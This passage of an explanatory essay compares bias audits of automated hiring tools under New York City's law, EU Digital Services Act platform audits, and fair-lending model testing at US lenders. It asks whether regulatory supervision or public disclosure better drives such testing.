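For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners during the law's first six months. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but did not think it worked well. Several blamed its definition of a covered tool. The researchers also read 46 public comments on the draft rules and found that civil-society groups had often asked the city to remove the words "substantially assist", because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted the words kept, and the city kept them. Some of the researchers had submitted comments on the civil-society side.

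Auditors also struggled to get data. The law makes employers responsible for the audit, but vendors usually hold the records, and some refused to share them or cited confidentiality agreements. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party". An employer could in principle be fined for lacking an audit that its vendor had made impossible.

The rules gave auditors little guidance on choosing data. The same auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of a dataset that gave excellent results. Others described guessing applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city prohibits. One client had no record of gender and assumed a 50/50 split because the national population is roughly half female. If an auditor assigned people to the two halves at random, the audit would be worthless, because the ratio of their selection rates would be close to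 1 however the tool treated women. In the retailer's case, where 80 of 200 applicants advanced, each half would contain about 40 successes among 100 people.

People in the new industry disagreed about what an auditor does. Some prepared companies for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on repairs, and some certified other people's audits. Several combined these services, and a few refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor should not give advice. Some employers had used their own staff as auditors, arguing that another department was independent enough. That would satisfy a broad definition of an audit, but the city's rules exclude the employer's own employees.

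The law had some useful effects. One auditor said clients had begun to document their systems. Another said this documentation helped staff across the client companies see that they were entitled to a say in how their company used AI. These are auditors' impressions of their own clients, from a period when hardly anyone had been through a second annual audit.

### What the published audits contain

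For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This can be consistent with the earlier study by Wright and colleagues, in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 20 independent ratios, each with a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56%. Some low ratios also depend on very few people. In an example in the city's rules, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. All the low ratios that Gerchick and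 colleagues found involved race or ethnicity, sometimes combined with sex.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some applicants whose race or sex was unknown. Under the rules, auditors must count these people but leave them out of the ratios. To see how much the missing data could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates each group could have had.

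The same example in the city's rules shows how this works. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, the most selected group. It also assessed 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. Assume that race was missing for all 250, and keep the white selection rate at 51.7%:

| Assumption about the 250 | Black selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rules require | 170 / 390 = 43.6% | 0.84 |
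| All Black and all rejected | 170 / 640 = 26.6% | 0.51 |
| All Black and all selected | 420 / 640 = 65.6% | 1.27 |
| 38 Black, the same share as among known applicants, and all 38 rejected | 170 / 428 = 39.7% | 0.77 |

In the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if everyone missing belonged to the group in question. Gerchick and colleagues consider that assumption unlikely. When they instead spread the missing people across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%. Both percentages show how often the published figures are compatible with a ratio below 0.8, and neither estimates how many tools discriminate.

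Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The rules allow test data when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports used it. One audit used applicant scores generated by a random number function, so it could not have detected bias. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

The real data could also be hard to interpret, because the rules let vendors pool records from several employers. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue tools seemed to contain results from the same analyses. This may be legal, but someone applying to JetBlue cannot tell from such a report how the tool treats JetBlue's applicants. Pooling can also hide gaps in individual jobs, as the pymetrics data showed.

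For 86% of the audits, the researchers also could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, even though the law requires employers to publish it. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the group selected most often. Some employers replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so nobody could compare the two. One auditor stated in its reports whether a tool had "passed" various standards, and the researchers found no report in which it stated that a tool had failed.

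Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register, a standard format, version numbers for tools, and a requirement to keep old audits available. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on these issues, but they published their data and code for others to check. A register would make audits much easier to find and compare, but it would not reveal employers that had wrongly decided they didn't need an audit.

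### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. Applicants who do not know that software scored them are unlikely to complain, and those who tried may have had trouble reaching the department. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the state comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools never got to the right place.

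The comptroller's December 2025 report, which covered July 2023 to June 2025, called enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. A newsletter from the comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), added that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, which put it in much the same position as the students.

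The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including training staff, writing down procedures, handling complaints better, and, where appropriate, holding interviews and seeing demonstrations of tools. Demonstrations would help because an inspector could ask recruiters how they use the score.

Enforcement may become stricter under new leadership. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who is interested in algorithmic decisions. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Law firms sell this kind of advice, so they have a reason to emphasise the risk, but The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* also describes a city strategy based on enforcing existing laws.

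The audit rules seem to have stayed the same in 2026. The proposed rules that WilmerHale discusses concern hidden fees and customer-service chatbots. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, which could lead to changes.

### The EU's platform audits

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission decides which platforms are large enough to need an audit, so a platform cannot avoid one by interpreting a definition in its own favour. The audits are annual and much broader than New York's. They cover how a platform assesses and reduces risks to fundamental rights, public health, democratic debate and children, as well as its rules on advertising, content moderation and recommendations. They also cover voluntary commitments, such as codes of conduct.

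The evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but the rules set no general thresholds. The first auditors followed ISAE 3000, an accounting standard for reviewing things other than past financial information. Its methods include inspecting documents, watching a procedure, questioning staff, getting confirmation from outsiders and repeating a procedure independently. Solarova and colleagues argue in *Beyond the Checkbox* that these methods suit systems that stay the same until someone deliberately changes them. A recommender system may retrain on new data every day, so a control that worked during the auditor's visit may not work a month later.

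The four public reports they read, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, took up about 180 pages. One legal duty shows how differently auditors can interpret the same words. Platforms may not target advertising through profiling based on sensitive data, such as health, sexual orientation or political opinions:

- For YouTube, EY relied on a list of permitted targeting options that contained no sensitive categories.
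- For Facebook and Instagram, EY noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for the data they used.
- For TikTok, KPMG tested whether the system blocked advertisements containing forbidden keywords.

A platform could pass all three checks and still show an advertisement mainly to people with a particular illness, if its software learned to find them from the videos they watched. EY also wrote that YouTube could distinguish minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but the public report included no accuracy figure or explanation of how EY had tested this.

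The missing figures may exist, but Solarova and colleagues could not see the confidential annexes, which contain detailed technical procedures. They therefore could not tell whether an auditor had done too little or had only published too little. They also could not check that the auditors did what they described. The Commission receives the reports and may be able to answer some of these questions, but the public cannot.

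Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests with simulated users, for example to see which advertisements a platform shows to accounts that behave like children's. They research such methods, so they have a stake in the proposal, but the tests would examine what the platform does, not just its documents.

After the audit, the Commission can begin enforcement if it finds a breach. Enforcement can also limit an audit. KPMG gave no opinion on one of TikTok's duties to protect minors because the Commission was already investigating.

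### How US lenders test their models

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about fair lending, the US rules against discrimination in credit. Everyone who worked at a lender covered by these laws described a dedicated team. The tests differed from one lender to another, but often followed four steps:

1. **Risk triage.** The team rates each model by what it does and how directly it affects customers. A model that approves loans gets much closer scrutiny than one with little effect on borrowers.
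2. **Variable review.** The team removes protected characteristics and looks for proxies. Many lenders sort variables into red ones that developers may not use, yellow ones that need more analysis, and green ones with a clear connection to credit.
3. **Disparate impact testing.** For the riskiest models, the team compares groups using impact ratios or differences in average scores, and asks whether any gap is both statistically and practically significant. Lenders often lack records of borrowers' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses.
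4. **Search for a less discriminatory model.** If the gap is too large, the team looks for an alternative that performs about as well.

The quality of the work varies most in the fourth step. Most participants described "drop-one" analysis, in which developers remove one variable, retrain the model, put the variable back and try the next. A few described generating thousands of models and picking the fairest of those that performed within 1 or 2% of the best.

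Invented results for a loan model show why the method matters:

| Model | AUROC | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.780 | 0.72 |
| Without variable A | 0.779 | 0.73 |
| Without variable B | 0.778 | 0.73 |
| Without variable C | 0.741 | 0.85 |
| Without A and B | 0.774 | 0.82 |

Variables A and B contain much of the same information, so removing only one of them changes little. Removing C reduces the gap but lowers accuracy too much. A team that removed one variable at a time, a method called drop-one analysis, could truthfully report that it had found no good alternative, even though removing A and B together would have raised the ratio above 0.8 and reduced AUROC by less than 1%. The problem is worse in complex models with hundreds of related variables, and several participants considered drop-one analysis out of date.

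Even a good alternative may go unused, because the business side of the company usually decides. Some lenders rejected any loss of performance. One participant said developers treated a change of 0.000001 in AUROC as meaningful. Another pointed out that the same companies might let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5% before retraining it, and asked why they could not accept such a loss to reduce discrimination.

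Lawyers' caution also limited the work. US law forbids lenders from basing decisions on race, and many lenders took this to mean that developers should not see data on race, even to reduce a gap between racial groups. At some companies, developers could not see the test results either. The fair lending team told them to change the model but could not tell them what was wrong with it.

One lender searched widely for fairer models. Another often did not test standard credit models because its lawyers were confident they could justify those models. Some teams spent much of their time writing memos to defend a model the company had already decided to use. The law covers several protected characteristics, but one engineer said lenders mostly tested for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

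### Why lenders do the tests

Participants mostly credited the regulators. Financial regulators can regularly send examiners into a lender's offices, even if no one has complained. They can ask how the lender tests its models, tell it to correct weaknesses, and begin enforcement if it does not. By contrast, the EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints from workers and job applicants.

A lawyer at one lender said the company searched for less discriminatory models more "to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam" than because it feared a lawsuit. Examiners expected a documented search, so the company conducted one. Fair lending teams also used news of other companies' settlements to persuade colleagues, so enforcement and supervision probably reinforced each other.

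This arrangement depends on what regulators choose to examine. Black and colleagues point out that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in effect stopped checking for disparate impact before it changed Regulation B. It did this without a new law or rule, by writing in a memo that it would not pursue bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence". The interviews took place before the Regulation B change, so they describe a stronger regime than the one lenders face now.

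The participants may also have made their employers sound better than they were. Of the more than 100 people invited, 35 took part, none from smaller lenders or state regulators. Fair lending staff are probably right about which arguments persuade their managers, but their jobs exist because of the examinations.

### Whether supervision matters more than publication

Black and colleagues conclude that supervision has been essential to getting lenders to test their models. Evidence from hiring supports this. US law also prohibits disparate impact in employment, rejected applicants can sue, and New York requires audits to be published. But nobody routinely inspects employers, and few have published an audit. This suggests that companies take testing seriously when they expect someone with power over them to ask for the results.

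Several other differences could explain much of the contrast:

- **Coverage.** A bank cannot decide that it is not a lender, whereas a New York employer can decide that its software does not "substantially assist" recruiters. A clearer definition might have produced many more audits without any inspections.
- **Time.** Fair lending laws date from 1968 and 1974. Researchers studied New York's law in its first 16 months and the EU's audits in their first year.
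- **Data.** Lenders have used scoring models for decades and can see who repays. Employers often have poor records of who performs well, and there are far more of them to inspect.
- **Publication.** Lending has its own disclosure rules. Mortgage lenders have to publish details of individual loans, which regulators and borrowers' lawyers can use to look for discrimination. Examiners may owe some of their influence to this data.

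New York was also a poor test of whether publishing audits works, because the city had no central register, accepted audits with large gaps and rarely checked them. New York shows that publication achieves little when companies decide for themselves whether they must publish and nobody follows up, but a well-designed disclosure law might do better.

In the EU, sending audit reports to a regulator has not been enough on its own. The Commission receives every audit, yet the first public versions were uneven. An examiner who can ask for a model's test results and come back the next year has more influence than an official who receives a finished report. The Commission can also investigate, though, and may do so more often as it learns what the reports leave out.

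Supervision is secret, which is a serious disadvantage. Because a New York employer had to publish its audit, researchers discovered that the audit used random numbers. If a lender submitted something equally poor and an examiner accepted it, the public would probably never find out. Black and colleagues had to interview people in confidence to learn even the basic steps that lenders follow. Publication can expose a lazy regulator as well as a bad audit. But supervision can reach a company that has published nothing, so a law could require both.

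None of these studies measured whether discrimination fell. The interviews are good evidence that examinations led lenders to run tests, but weaker evidence that the tests changed who got a loan. A lender can satisfy the examiner by documenting its search for alternative models and still keep the original, in which case no borrower benefits.

Current events may provide better evidence. Federal examiners are retreating from disparate impact, while borrowers can still try to sue under the statute. If lenders now disband their fair lending teams or stop looking for alternatives, supervision probably kept the work going. If they carry on, lawsuits, state regulators or habit must matter more than the participants thought. In New York, enforcement may increase instead. If the department starts inspecting employers that have posted nothing, and many more audits appear under the same publication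 rules, it will be hard to argue that the definition was the only problem.
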